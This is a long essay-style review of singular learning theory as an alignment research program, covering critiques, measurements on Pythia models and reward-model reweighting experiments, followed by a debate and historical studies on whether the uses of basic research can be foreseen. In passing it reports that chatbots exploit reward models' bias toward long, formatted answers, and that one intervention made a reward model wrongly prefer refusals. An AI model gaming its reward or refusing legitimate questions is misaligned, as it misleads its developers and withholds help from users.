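| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | B |
| 180,000 | 2,405 | 2,402 | B, barely |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 | A |

The learner favors B until about 180,000 examples, then favors A. The switch is abrupt because belief depends exponentially on F. By 190,000 examples, the odds favor A by more than a million to one. SLT researchers call this a phase transition and look for similar switches in real training, where a model might suddenly replace one algorithm with another.

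If two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and the learner favors the one with the lower λ. This case matters most for alignment, because a model that has learned what its developers intended and one that has learned something else may do equally well in training.

The exact definition of λ uses the region of weight settings near a solution where the loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as close in loss.

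For a single weight w whose error grows like w², the region is |w| < √ε and λ is 1/2. If the error grows like w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the error adds nothing to λ. In a model where the data determine all d weights in the ordinary way, λ is d/2, which is the penalty for complexity in classical statistics. But weights in a network can compensate for one another. If the output depends only on u + v, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so these two weights together contribute 1/2 instead of 1. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular.

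Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights and let them wander at random, with one force pulling them toward low loss and another tethering them to the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start),

where β controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. With nβ = 1,000 and an average rise of 0.03, the estimate would be 30. A solution in a wide, flat valley gives a small rise and a low λ̂.

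### Whether a low λ means a simple function

In November 2023, Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, disputed that SLT explains why neural networks generalize, meaning why they do well on examples they haven't trained on. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* illustrates the puzzle with a polynomial of degree 500,000. Fitted to 50,000 points, it has so much freedom left over that it will probably predict new points very badly. Yet a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images. The network's redundant weights don't solve the puzzle, because the same network can often learn random labels too, so it could have learned a solution that does badly on new images.

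SLT seems to offer an answer. The learner favors a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalize. Skalse denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function. His counterexample is a machine with fifteen parameters,

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

which has seen only the point x = 1, f(x) = 1. Many curves fit, including the constant 1 and x⁴. Skalse argued that the machine has more ways to change its parameters without changing the function around a complicated solution than around a simple one, so it would favor the complicated one.

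The arithmetic may not work for this machine. Both the constant 1 and x⁴ leave ten directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function, and Daniel Murfet, replying to Skalse, wasn't sure which kind of solution had the lower λ. But he agreed that somebody could build a machine with the property Skalse wanted. A simple example has one weight, w, and computes f(x) = (1 − w²)x². At w = 0 it computes x², and at w = 1 it computes zero. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 changes the multiplier by only 0.01, but moving it from 1 to 0.9 changes the multiplier by 0.19. So this machine has a flatter valley and a lower λ when it represents x² (λ = 1/4) than when it represents the simpler function, zero (λ = 1/2).

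Skalse concludes from this that SLT's theorems can't show which functions neural networks in particular tend to choose. That depends on the learner's initial beliefs about the weights and on which function each setting of the weights produces, and the theorems hold for almost any choice of either. The theorems do guarantee good predictions, but only on average over the problems that are likely under the learner's own initial beliefs, which Skalse calls "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". He also points out that the theorems describe what happens with unlimited data, where older theories already explain why learners succeed.

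He prefers the explanation that, in neural networks, exponentially more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and training picks almost at random among the settings that fit the training data. He argues that anyone who accepts this no longer needs SLT to explain generalization.

Murfet answered that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting of a particular model's weights, not how simple a function is in itself. It can therefore be low for a function that people find complicated. He then separated two questions. The first is how models with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, when classical statistics penalizes every parameter. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering this, although he listed several gaps in the argument. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalize on the data people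 care about. He conceded that SLT is far from answering this. He thought it had at least reduced the problem to why networks have a low λ on natural data, which he couldn't explain.

Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that introductions to SLT had encouraged some readers to think the second question was solved. Skalse did think that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and he expected SLT to help explain sudden changes during training.

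In this exchange, SLT's supporters lost the claim that the theory explains why networks generalize so well, but the program's path to impact doesn't depend on that claim. A developer choosing between two datasets needs to know what their particular network will learn from each, and a theory could help with this choice without explaining generalization overall. Skalse's point still limits how useful λ is to the developer, because the learner favors solutions with a lower λ, and those may not be the ones the developer wants.

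### Finite data and gradient descent

Dmitry Vaintrob, who earlier defended interpretability against claims that it is impossible, raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that SLT's predictions are correct for a fixed network with enough data, but thinks the amount of data a realistic network needs might be exponential in its number of parameters. He calls the claim that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for such networks.

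To illustrate his objection, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + 0.000001v². With 10,000 examples, moving v from 0 to 1 adds only 0.01 to the total error, so the data barely constrain v and λ looks like 1/2. With 100 million examples, the same move adds 100, so the data constrain both weights and λ is 1, the same as in classical statistics. An almost redundant weight therefore stops looking redundant in the large-data limit that the theorem describes. Real networks have some exact redundancies, but Vaintrob thinks their effect is small compared with the redundancy that researchers measure.

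SLT could still be a good approximation at intermediate amounts of data if a network's directions divided cleanly into those that matter and those that hardly do, but Vaintrob argues that they often don't. One of his examples is approximating a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones. The table is a sum of components whose strength, in real networks, falls off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th component, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. The thousandth component is then still between an eighth and a thirtieth as strong as the first, so there is no obvious point at which to treat the rest as zero. An exact formula exists for Bayesian learning on this problem, and Vaintrob finds that the SLT approximation doesn't even match its rate of growth.

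An independent test supports him on the missing gap. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with a billion parameters. They calculated how steeply the loss rises around each of its 144 components. If SLT's limit described the model well, the estimate of λ should have leveled off as they raised the setting that stands in for the amount of data. Instead, it kept growing, and over the upper part of the range, a hundredfold increase in the setting multiplied the estimate by about sixteen.

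Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. On this model, the wandering weights moved by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate described models other than the trained one. When the researchers tightened the tether enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the tether. They therefore used a different method that kept to weights that preserved the predictions. Its estimate typically differed by only about 0.03% from the one given by ordinary curvature, the Fisher information, which statisticians have long used. The problem lies in the estimator and doesn't affect Watanabe's theorems, but most of SLT's evidence about networks comes from such estimates.

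Both objections would apply even to a perfect Bayesian learner. Real developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Skalse doesn't think this difference matters much, because experiments have found that gradient descent and Bayesian learning give similar results. Wang and Murfet call the similarity a hypothesis with some support. One commenter on Skalse's post thought the difference mattered much more than many people realize, and gave the example of small networks trained to add numbers and take the remainder, which sometimes memorize their examples even though a general solution exists. A developer who relied on the free energy formula to rule out a dangerous solution would have to worry about such cases.

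Vaintrob still admires much of the program's experimental work. He thinks researchers at Timaeus have found quantities that reveal something real about learning and don't depend on the assumptions about singularities. He and Nina Panickssery found that λ̂ tracks the description length of the learned algorithm, both in networks that generalize and in those that memorize. He would rather describe such results in the language of physics than present them as confirmations of SLT. If he is right, the methods could be useful even where the theorems don't apply.

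### The path from data to behavior

Developers align models using data such as examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, and written principles, but this data never completely specifies what a model should do. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance about a widely deployed, generally intelligent system.

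SLT's supporters hope to trace how training data shape the loss landscape, how the landscape determines the algorithm a network learns, and how that algorithm makes the network behave in unfamiliar situations. They could then predict a network's behavior from its training data, or choose data to produce the behavior they want. The people who prepare training data at an AI company could use this knowledge to decide what to include and how much weight to give it.

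When Ryan Greenblatt, who had set a strict standard for explanations in interpretability, discussed SLT with Murfet in 2024, he could think of no use for it that seemed both plausible and considerably valuable. He agreed that understanding training better was probably good for safety, but thought this was a weak reason to pursue SLT compared with more direct theories of impact. The program had shown that estimates of λ mark the stages in which a small language model acquires its abilities. Greenblatt replied that researchers could find out when a model acquires an ability by testing for it. He also doubted that a large model has distinct stages to detect, since many small transitions probably happen all the time.

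Murfet answered that the researchers had deliberately chosen cases they could check by other means, to find out whether the measurements worked. He also gave an example of a finding that testing would not obviously have revealed. He had used the free energy formula to predict stages of training in which the loss hardly changes but λ falls, because the network is finding a simpler way to do the same thing. His group then observed one such stage in small language models and two in small networks trained on a statistical task. But he admitted that the approach had not yet been proven useful.

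Greenblatt also said he would change his mind if SLT made interesting predictions about some case, or notably improved people's ability to predict how a model will behave. This is a reasonable request, and SLT researchers have since published several results relevant to it.

### Measurements on language models

The program began with networks of about three million parameters. By 2026, according to Ji and colleagues, researchers had applied its methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to another model with 9 billion. These are still much smaller than the most capable models, but they are large enough for researchers to learn something about real language models from the measurements.

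*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares λ̂ in the Pythia models with how far the models can be compressed, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Theory predicts a connection, because a model whose weights need less precision should take fewer bits to write down. The paper reports that the two are closely related, in some cases linearly. This is good evidence that λ̂ measures something real in large networks, whatever its exact relation to the theorems. It reaches the first of the five links, a result, but an engineer who wants to know how far a model can be compressed can test that directly, without estimating λ̂.

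Another line of work studies how a network would respond to small changes in its training data. Its central quantity is the susceptibility. Suppose the training data contained slightly more of one example. The susceptibility says how much some measured property of the network would change. Researchers don't have to retrain the network to find out. They let the weights wander, as when estimating λ, and record both the property φ and the loss ℓ on the example in question. The susceptibility is

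χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where L is the average loss on all the data and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If φ is high whenever the network does unusually badly on the example, more of that example in training should push φ down.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. For each token, they recorded how the model's attention heads would respond to more of it, then grouped tokens with similar responses. This gave 510 groups that people could interpret. One contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, another the words "True" and "False", and another left brackets that follow the name of a function. The groups remained coherent in models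 with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a somewhat larger Pythia model. The agreement matters because the methods are so different. Sparse autoencoders find features in a network's activity, while susceptibilities depend on how the loss responds to changes in the weights. But the match also means that this work has the same problem as the previous program, since developers have not so far been able to tell from a list of readable features whether a model is safe. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that they can, and their result also stops at the first link.

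The study of Pythia-1B is the most direct check on whether SLT's measurements identify the parts of a network that do a particular job. The model had to choose the right closing bracket for strings of nested brackets. Ji and colleagues first used interpretability methods, without any SLT, to find 26 components that carry out the task in five stages. They then estimated λ for every component and compared that ranking with a ranking by the effect of switching each one off. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On brackets in ordinary text it was only 0.16, though the researchers hadn't identified the circuit there.

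They also followed the model through 154 stages of its training. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance, with a median of 0.51. But nearly all of this came from a trend shared across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the importance of a typical component instead of its own. A more specific measure is how much the predictions change when someone scales a component's output slightly up or down. Its changes tracked the component's own importance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.97. An auditor watching an ability form during training would have little reason to prefer an estimate of λ to this simpler measure.

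### Working backwards from structure to data

The path to impact requires researchers to choose data as well as interpret networks, and Wang and Murfet were the first to show that susceptibilities could help them choose data. In their method, called patterning, researchers measure how each part of the data would affect the properties they care about, decide how they want those properties to change, and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce that result.

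Suppose each unit of extra weight on examples of type P raises some property by 3, and each unit on examples of type Q lowers it by 1. To raise the property by 5 with the smallest overall change, the method adds 1.5 units of weight to P and removes 0.5 units from Q, since 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5. With many properties and thousands of examples, the calculation has the same form. If χ is the table of susceptibilities and dμ is the desired change, the change in the data is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that such a table has.

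In the first experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control the formation of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. They used a language model with three million parameters and identified the tokens most closely tied to these heads. They then trained four new models with those tokens removed from the loss, four that gave them normal weight, four that gave them double weight and four that gave them quadruple weight. When the tokens were removed, almost no induction heads formed. Extra weight made the heads form earlier, and the models with quadruple weight often had three, where normal models typically had one.

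This result confirms the prediction, but someone could have guessed it. Induction heads help a model predict repeated text, so there is no pressure to develop them when training doesn't reward those predictions. The second experiment is more interesting because it was an attempt to choose between two algorithms that do equally well on the training data.

Networks learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking that the brackets nest properly or just by counting them. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores near 1 and one that counts scores near 0. Of 100 networks trained on the original data, most counted, and the average score on the omitted strings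 was 0.310.

Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for one algorithm but not the other. They found that strings that nest correctly except for two extra closing brackets at the end raise λ for the nesting algorithm and hardly affect it for the counting one. They added more of these strings and trained another 100 networks. All of them learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. Both algorithms reject the added strings, so the labels on these examples didn't favor either one.

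The opposite intervention was less successful. Wang and Murfet added strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets, which they expected to make counting more complex. The average score rose to 0.497, but the measured λ fell for both algorithms, and much more for nesting, so the intervention worked for a reason they hadn't intended. They suggest that the method may be reaching its limits here, because its mathematics assumes tiny changes in the data and these changes were large.

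That is a problem if the aim is to control models by understanding them, because a developer who is right for the wrong reason can't tell when the method will fail. The researchers also had advantages that a developer would lack. They knew both algorithms in advance, had trained networks of each kind, and could use the strings omitted from training to tell the networks apart. A developer with such strings could add them to the training set. The method would be most valuable for a fault nobody knows how to test for, but it would then be hard to find a network with that fault to measure.

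Wang and Murfet admit that the measurements take a lot of computing and that they haven't yet connected the properties they control with safety. When they wrote, patterning had worked only on small models and simple tasks, so the method in that form doesn't reach the second link.

### Correcting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a problem developers face. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers according to what people prefer. Reward models tend to give high scores to long answers with headings and lists, whether or not they are correct, and chatbots learn to exploit this.

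The researchers trained a reward model with nine billion parameters on 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. They tested it on RM-Bench, which separates style from correctness. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. A model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

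They measured how each training pair affected the three scores, calculated weights for the pairs that were meant to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it with those weights. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, and for those they swapped which answer counted as better. In a second version, they set separate targets for five subjects, such as code and mathematics. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

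| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| New weights, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0. The researchers wanted some of that fall, because a model that ignores style loses an unfair advantage on Easy comparisons. On Hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for ordinary chat but barely changed for code.

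One side effect was serious. RM-Bench includes questions on sensitive subjects that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. On the Easy comparisons for these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, little better than guessing. The weights helped Wang and colleagues find the cause. A small class of the training pairs compared a full answer with a short refusal. The full answer is usually the right one in these pairs, so a general push against length also pushed the model toward wrongly preferring refusals. An experiment on those pairs confirmed that they largely explained the drop. A developer could usefully trace faults to particular examples in this way before releasing a model, but the method gave the researchers no warning of the damage before they observed it.

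The new method is at best slightly ahead of SteerRM, a rival that suppresses formatting features found by a sparse autoencoder and needs no retraining. SteerRM's best gain on Hard comparisons was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when it also used RM-Bench to choose the features, but it was working on different reward models, so the comparison is only rough. The new method did far better than a simple baseline that weighted the pairs by length alone. The weights calculated on the nine-billion-parameter model also corrected a smaller and a larger model of the same family, so one set of measurements could serve several models.

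Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weaker because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. The Hard score therefore shows that the method can change a score its users chose to target. The other test, RewardBench 2, is more independent, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy on it fell in both versions.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to SLT. Influence functions are an older technique for measuring how training examples affect a model's predictions. In the earlier experiments, Wang and Murfet distinguished patterning from influence functions by saying that patterning targets properties inside the network. But the reward-model experiment targeted losses on a benchmark, which is what influence functions usually deal with. The calculation of the weights uses neither λ nor the free energy formula. SLT contributed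 a proof that the measurements are reliable given enough data, and the belief that how the loss varies around a solution reflects how the network computes its answers. Vaintrob would probably count this as another success for the physics of learning that doesn't depend on singularities.

Even so, this is the program's first result to reach the second link, a method that works on something like the systems people build. It also partly meets Greenblatt's request, because the measurements predicted which changes in the data would shift the model's preferences. They predicted the size of the shifts less well, so the researchers tried a range of targets and strengths and picked the ones that worked.

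No company is known to have trained a released model in this way, so the third link is missing. Several Timaeus researchers, including Murfet, have since helped start an organization called Resolution. Its founders say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works in the most capable systems.

The founders also accept a limit that better measurements would not remove. They wrote in 2026 that SLT might supply "the knobs" but "not the settings for those knobs", meaning that it could show when and how to intervene in training to change a model's behavior, but not what the behavior should be. They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the reward-model experiment, the settings came from a benchmark with answers that somebody had already marked as correct.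 Developers would have no such benchmark for a model whose work people can no longer check.

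## Whether the uses of early science can be foreseen

Critics of interpretability, agent foundations and singular learning theory all want researchers to explain in advance how somebody would use their results. Richard Ngo thinks this is often the wrong thing to ask. If nobody can foresee what an important discovery will be good for, a program with no theory of impact may still deserve support.

### Ngo's argument

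Ngo first made this argument in 2023, in reply to Segerie's critique of interpretability. He wrote that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Someone who didn't yet know what electricity was could not have described its useful applications, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Much of Segerie's critique took the form "I don't see how this would help". Ngo objected to this in particular, because nobody will see how to do something until someone invents a technique for it.

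He thought alignment researchers did too much backchaining and too little "forward-chaining", which means looking for investigations that give useful feedback and a better understanding of how the world works. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault. He saw interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and considered that reason enough to recommend it.

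He returned to the subject in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its shift to a more pragmatic approach. He wrote that important contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who think about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years will avoid the work that leads to them. He also offered a version he called provocative, that identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

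The claim about motives could be true even if people can foresee some uses. A researcher who has to justify every project may choose duller ones, whether or not the justifications are accurate.

Ngo feared that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on fundamental understanding before they knew what they were losing. He complained of a "marginalist" outlook in the field, then admitted that the word covered two things. Some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were producing evidence to persuade politicians. Others were trying to align models by engineering, and he wanted more of them to try by science. He used "science" to mean work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether it had worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of how AI might develop, was surprised that Ngo had named him as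 an example. He said his group was making ambitious plans to solve approximately all the problems.

Vaintrob takes a similar view in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, relying less on history. People understand much more about AI than they did a few years ago, and he expects this to continue, but they don't know what they will learn or how it will fit with governments and industry. He therefore sees little point in writing a complete plan that goes from, say, a measure of creativity in image generators to saving the world.

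### What Segerie, Shah and Dai answered

Segerie replied that Ngo's argument, that the uses of research will become clear later, could defend any research, even research that will never be useful. He saw no way to find out whether a research direction was promising except to examine it and list its main difficulties.

Ngo offered Segerie another way to choose research, which was to look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality. He said that a stricter standard would have ruled out almost all great science. He also used his own standard to turn down another commenter's suggestion, the neural tangent kernel, a theory that treats a very wide network as if its internal features never changed during training. Ngo thought it couldn't do much to connect networks with the real world. He preferred a paper by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick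 that traces the success of neural networks to properties of the world such as symmetry.

So Segerie was wrong that the argument leaves no way to compare programs, but Ngo's standard compares them only as science. A funder could use it to guess which program will produce important knowledge, but not whether that knowledge would reduce harm from AI. The standard also counts against agent foundations, where Altair and others work without experiments and get hardly any rapid feedback. Yet in 2025 Ngo named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

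Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed here should generally prefer it. When Ngo explained that he had meant engineering as opposed to science, Shah said the same of engineering and added that the word now covered much of what most people would call science. He said that chain-of-thought monitoring and other methods could decide whether a catastrophe happens, although people might not know in advance that these methods would be enough.

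Ngo replied that this amounts to hoping for luck, and that engineering work can easily do harm. Shah agreed that it could, as almost any action can, but expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. By then they disagreed more about alignment than about the history of science. Incremental work is the natural choice if partial protections add up, but it may not be enough if developers must get a powerful system right the first time. Shah's claim about history also has a gap, because most researchers do incremental work, so most progress would come from it even if each of them achieved less than the average theorist.

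The Google DeepMind team had expected an objection like Ngo's. They accept that undirected science may produce rarer but larger successes, but think there is probably too much of it already because many researchers enjoy it most. They also think that persevering with a great idea is easier than recognizing one.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, accepted that curiosity leads to discoveries but asked whether it had also led to the danger from AI. He suggested that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until companies began to compete for profit. He was reluctant to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because some safety problems are hard for developers to recognize, and someone who solves only the obvious ones may hasten the release of a system that still has the others. He thought his own early interest in cryptocurrency might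 also have done more harm than good.

Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first decades were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and to scores that were easier to measure. On his account, the trouble came from too little curiosity of the right kind. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory afterwards. He suspected that early critics of deep learning had complained that it explained nothing about cognition, but he had not looked this up and suggested checking.

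Dai's point still holds despite this reply. An unexpected use is a bonus in most sciences, but in AI it may be a way to build more powerful systems, so a funder who supports research for its unforeseeable uses has to accept the bad ones too.

### Galileo, Newton and the steam engine

Ngo's examples are all famous successes. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, with at least as much curiosity as he brought to mechanics, and nobody cites that as a reason to fund research without asking what it is for. People mostly remember the undirected work that changed the world, so a list of great discoveries can't show how often such work proves useful.

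The examples also only partly support Ngo's claim, because Galileo did try to justify his work by its practical value. In 1609 he presented his telescope to the Venetian government as a way to spot ships at a distance. After he found moons around Jupiter, he proposed to the Spanish crown that sailors use them as a clock to find their longitude. The method later worked on land but was impractical on a moving ship. So Galileo could name a use, but he was partly wrong about it, and it was much less important than what astronomy eventually made possible. This supports a weaker version of Ngo's claim, that scientists can often name some use for their work but seldom the most important one.

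The delays between scientific discoveries and their practical uses are long and uneven. Ørsted showed in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, and companies were operating telegraphs within about twenty years. Faraday discovered in 1831 how to produce a current with a moving magnet, but public power stations opened only in the 1880s. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. About eighty years passed before navigators had lunar tables accurate enough to find their longitude, and nobody launched a satellite until 1957.

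Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the steam engine to argue for theory. Engineers had improved it by trial and error, at ever higher pressures. In 1817 a boat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee on steam engine safety. The committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. By Hoogland's account, it also saw a need for long-term research into how gases behave at high pressure. The deeper theory, thermodynamics, followed two to five decades later. Hoogland compares the valves and pressure tests to the guardrails and capability tests that AI companies use now, and hopes that singular learning theory will become the equivalent of thermodynamics.

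The steam engine is a very different case from Ngo's, because people knew what they wanted thermodynamics for. Sadi Carnot, who began the theory in 1824, was asking how much work an engine can get out of heat. The case shows that useful theory can start from a practical problem. It is less encouraging about safety, because the first protections came from rules that engineers could apply without the theory, and passengers would have waited decades for anything better.

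### Project Hindsight

A few people have tried to study the matter systematically. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight, under Chalmers Sherwin and Colonel Raymond Isenson, to find out what it was getting for its research money. The project published its first results in 1966 and its final report in 1969 (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project Hindsight*).

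Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a cargo plane and a night-vision scope. They compared most of these with an earlier system that did roughly the same job, listed what was new, and traced each new element back to the people who had thought of it. They counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible. The teams went back only to 1945, spent about three months on each system, and found 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

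Sherwin and Isenson classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected science, which is research done to extend knowledge without a particular problem in mind. Nearly 95% came from people responding to a recognized military need.

Scientists were angry. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, a draft had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", and the authors softened it after federal science agencies complained. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 report in Physics Today, describes the continuing criticism and notes that federal research officials thought the study had no direct bearing on whether basic research in general is useful. The Pentagon did not turn against basic research. A task force of its Defense Science Board recommended vigorous support for a broad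 program, with increases of 8 to 10% a year for five years.

The most serious objection is to the cutoff. By the project's own figures, basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. An undirected discovery made in 1946 would barely have had time to appear in a missile of the mid-1960s, and one made in 1935 didn't count. The final report acknowledges this, saying that the teams did not study the role of basic science and that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor.

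Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher at the National Science Foundation, objected that the teams gave every event the same weight. The transistor, one of the few scientific events, counted for no more than a better component in a naval mine.

Several other findings in the final report support Ngo's argument. The teams worked backwards from weapons because scientists, especially those doing the most basic work, seldom know many of the eventual uses of their discoveries. Even engineers with a definite goal were poor at foreseeing what they would need. Planners began developing three of the systems after being assured that the necessary knowledge existed, but it didn't. For the second Minuteman missile, 60% of the events happened after development had begun.

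The project also found that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from outside the circle of recognized experts. In the cases it looked into, the scientist's peers had doubted the approach, and the scientist left them and found money elsewhere. A funder who had asked those peers whether the work had a plausible path to use would probably have been told no. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several independent sources of money.

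The project's most useful finding for alignment falls between Ngo's position and Segerie's. Four bodies of scientific work mattered to many of the weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, and the people who guided it couldn't have said which missile would use their results. But they were acutely aware of the problems that design engineers faced.

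### Why TRACES found the opposite

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968) followed five innovations back about fifty years. The five were the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in electronics) and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. About 70% of the events its researchers identified were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge. About 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% development.

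| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers traced | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on older ones | 5 new civilian innovations |
| How far back they went | To 1945, about 20 years | About 50 years |
| Where they stopped | After the system's development | When the innovation appeared |
| Who paid | A buyer of weapons | A funder of basic science |
| Share of events from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

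Most people attribute the difference to the time window, and the TRACES figures can be used to test that explanation. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. If TRACES had looked back only 20 years, it would have kept 21 of the non-mission events and about 12 of the mission-oriented ones. Assuming all 10 development events fell within the window, non-mission research would have made up 21 of 43 events. The shorter window would therefore have lowered its share from 70% to about half, which is still far above 0.3%.

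Much of the remaining difference between the two results, each of which suited its sponsor, probably comes from what the researchers chose to trace. Hindsight's teams asked what made a new missile better than the last one, and left out everything the two had in common, which included most of the physics. The TRACES researchers asked where a new kind of thing had come from, and stopped tracing when it first appeared, before the years of engineering that usually follow. Definitions also mattered, because each innovation in TRACES had its own team, which decided for itself what counted as non-mission, and a strict reading could move many events into that class.

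Hindsight's defenders can fairly reply that if important science lay just beyond the 20-year limit, one might expect more events near that limit, but the teams found fewer. This suggests that once a technology exists, later improvements depend little on new basic science.

If that is right, the disagreement between the two studies resembles the one between Shah and Ngo. Someone who thinks safety will come from better versions of present training and monitoring should expect the pattern in Hindsight, while someone who thinks it requires a kind of system nobody can yet build should expect the pattern in TRACES. A funder cannot tell from either study which pattern fits alignment.

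Both studies also began with successes and traced them backwards. Like a list of great discoveries, they therefore leave out the failures, which are needed to compare how often directed and undirected research succeed. Suppose a country funds 1,000 undirected projects, of which 20 lead to something useful, and 100 directed projects, of which 5 do. Undirected research would account for 80% of the useful results, even though a directed project was two and a half times as likely to succeed.

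### Patents, papers and grants

Later researchers used citations to study far more cases. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. They gave a paper a distance of one if a patent cites it directly, two if no patent cites it but a paper of distance one does, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. The typical distance was two to four steps.

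This is good evidence that science and invention are closely connected, and that the people who write a paper are often several steps removed from the people who use it. It is weaker evidence that the papers were useful. If each paper cites 20 others, a single cited paper may lead back to as many as 8,000 others three steps away, and the inventor may have needed none of them. Inventors, lawyers and patent examiners also add citations for legal reasons. Unlike the earlier studies, Ahmadpoor and Jones counted papers that never led to a patent, but their data can't show whether anybody foresaw the connection.

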